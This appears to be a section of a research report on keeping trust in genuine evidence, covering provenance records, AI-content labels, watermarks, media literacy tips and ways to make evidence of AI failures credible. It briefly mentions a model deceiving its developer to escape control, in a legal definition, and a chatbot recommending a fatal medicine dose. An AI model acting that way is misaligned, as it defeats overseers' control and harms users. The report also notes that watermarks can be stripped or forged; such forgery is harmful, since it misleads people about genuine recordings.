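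Genuine pictures and videos that lack a record may well lose trust. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, posts with intact records earned 0.08 points more trust when other posts had faulty records, which suggests that people judge pictures partly by comparison. The earlier model of political recordings also predicts a loss of trust, which would affect anyone whose phone cannot sign a video or whose app strips the record. A platform could reduce the harm by explaining that missing records are common, though it is unclear whether readers would take that in.

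### Labels on AI-generated material

Another approach is to label synthetic material, so that people have less reason to suspect everything else. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested several labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Every label lowered belief in the post. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. But every picture was a misleading AI image, so the experiments could not show how labels affect belief in true or authentic posts.

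Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) filled that gap in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Some participants saw no labels, and the others saw labels on most or all of the AI-generated images. The table shows how labelling changed belief.

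| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | Less belief | Less belief |
| Human-made image | No detectable change | More belief |

Participants correctly rejected slightly more false claims when the accompanying AI images were labelled (84.9%, compared with 82.1% without labels). Labelling did not make real photographs with true captions more believable, but it did have that effect on real photographs with false captions. People seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

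Overall, labels slightly reduced people's ability to tell true claims from false ones (d' fell from 0.47 to 0.41). This may be because half of the AI images illustrated true claims. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough images of this kind. Relying on the label would work better where most realistic AI images accompany false claims.

Participants also distrusted accurate labels. In the group where every label was correct, 48.9% thought some human-made images were mislabeled, although the question may have suggested the idea.

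Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found that labelling some AI images increased belief in authentic ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users six authentic images and six AI images, and two of their three groups saw labels on half of the AI images. Belief that the pictured events had happened, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.09 for the labelled images and rose by 0.024 for the authentic ones. It also rose by 0.011 for the unlabelled AI images, which could be chance. If that rise is real and stays the same size, labelling at least one in nine AI images would still lower belief in AI images overall.

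Höltervennhoff and colleagues could have missed a gain as small as 0.024. Two experiments with 11,044 people, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, support both sets of results. Labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and labels reduced belief in posts with AI images even when the posts' claims were true.

Other studies disagree about what labels do to belief. *It Works When It Works* found that labels had no effect on whether people thought political images were truthful. However, the labels made people think that humans had played less part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. A false label could therefore mislead people about where a genuine photograph came from. *Helping users to assess content online*, by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that labels combined with tools for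 users were best at helping people identify false content, without significantly reducing trust in true information. That result does not show that belief in true information increased.

### Synthetic does not mean false

In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that labeling content as AI-generated encourages people to confuse how it was made with whether it is true. An accurate article may contain AI-written sentences, and a real photograph may be used to illustrate a lie. They also warn that people will trust unlabeled content too much.

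The experiments partly support them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found both effects, and in the German experiment the label "AI-generated" lowered belief as much as "misleading" did. That comparison is less informative than it seems because the text under both labels mentioned AI. Another explanation for some of the lost belief comes from research cited by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which people distrusted headlines labelled "AI-generated" because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story. If that explanation is right, a label that said exactly what AI had done might reduce belief in true stories less.

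Labels that rely on invisible watermarks create another risk for genuine evidence. Germani and Spitale cite research in which attackers removed watermarks from AI output and added fake ones to human work. A politician's ally could add a watermark to an authentic recording and cite it as proof that AI made the recording, which would be more persuasive than a bare denial. Germani and Spitale would rather have people disclose how they used AI and teach readers to evaluate information, but they argue for this approach without testing it.

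The European Union has nevertheless made labelling a legal duty. Under its AI Act, companies that provide generators must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial, with some exceptions. Pawelczyk and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue. The Act scheduled these duties to begin in August 2026, although the European Commission had proposed giving companies more time to mark output from generators already on the market. Because the duties cover only synthetic material, any benefit to authentic material would have to come indirectly, through the small effect found in Germany.

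### Tips that promote reliable news

Most media literacy tips teach people what to distrust. In an experiment with 3,919 Americans, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) tested tips that encouraged people to trust reliable news. These tips increased acceptance and sharing of true news, while sceptical tips reduced acceptance and sharing of false news. A mixture of the two had both effects. The tips promoting reliable news also raised trust in traditional media.

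This is a direct success in restoring belief in genuine evidence. By contrast, in the three-country experiment by Hoes and others, ordinary news coverage of misinformation made people doubt true claims. The advantage over sceptical tips is less clear, because the different tips had effects that were more similar than different, and all of them helped people tell true news from false.

The mixed tips worked best when three quarters of the news was true, the most realistic proportion tested. However, participants judged news stories, and a reader can learn to trust a newspaper without getting better at judging an anonymous video. Such tips would help most with recordings that a trusted outlet has already checked.

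### Making evidence of AI failures easier to believe

None of these experiments used evidence about an AI system. The same methods could still help when a company claims a screenshot of its chatbot is fake, if they make outsiders less dependent on that company.

An AI provider could sign each answer, along with the time and model version, and give the user a copy. If the user published the conversation, anyone could check it with the provider's public key. Any change to the text would invalidate the signature, and the provider could not easily deny that an unaltered answer came from its model.

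Signatures offer much less protection when only the company keeps the records. Suppose a company has 10 million signed conversations and deletes 20 that show a dangerous failure. Every remaining signature is still valid, so an auditor who checks them will find nothing wrong. If one user in 20 had saved a signed copy, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of the deleted conversations survived. If the user's software saved copies automatically, the company would have almost no chance of hiding all 20.

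A public log could also stop a company from quietly rewriting its records. Feng and colleagues describe a working model, Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites in a public log that people can add to but not edit. An AI company could publish a hash of each conversation in a similar log without revealing the text. If the company later produced an altered version, its hash would not match the one in the log. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to log every conversation. Major web browsers address the equivalent problem by rejecting certificates that lack proof of logging, and a chatbot app could similarly warn users about answers that lack it.

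Tests that others can rerun reduce the need to trust the person who reports a failure. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for writing and running tests of AI models. If an evaluator shares the test code, the settings and the number of attempts, a sceptic can repeat the test and judge whether it was contrived. But the sceptic still depends on the model's developer for the version that failed, and the developer could fix the fault and then truthfully say nobody can reproduce it. The developer can't do this as easily when people can download the model and keep their own copy.

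Outside evaluators can examine material that a company will not publish, as METR did at Anthropic, but the public then has to trust the evaluator and accept the company's redactions. An evaluator who depends on the company's permission may also lose access after a damaging report. The AI Act partly addresses these problems for general-purpose models by letting the European Commission demand access and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The accused company then cannot choose who examines it, though the public still has to trust the Commission and its experts.

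The law can also require a company to report its own failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The Act also allows fines for failing to report or making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. As in Kartik's model, a penalty for lying gives the audience more reason to believe what a company says.

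Much still depends on the company, which usually discovers the incident and decides whether it meets the Act's narrow definition. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose of medicine to one user would probably not count. Members of the public can also submit reports, and the Act protects certain employees who raise concerns, so the state may hear from someone other than the company. But the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, so a reader who doubts a leaked report cannot look up the original.
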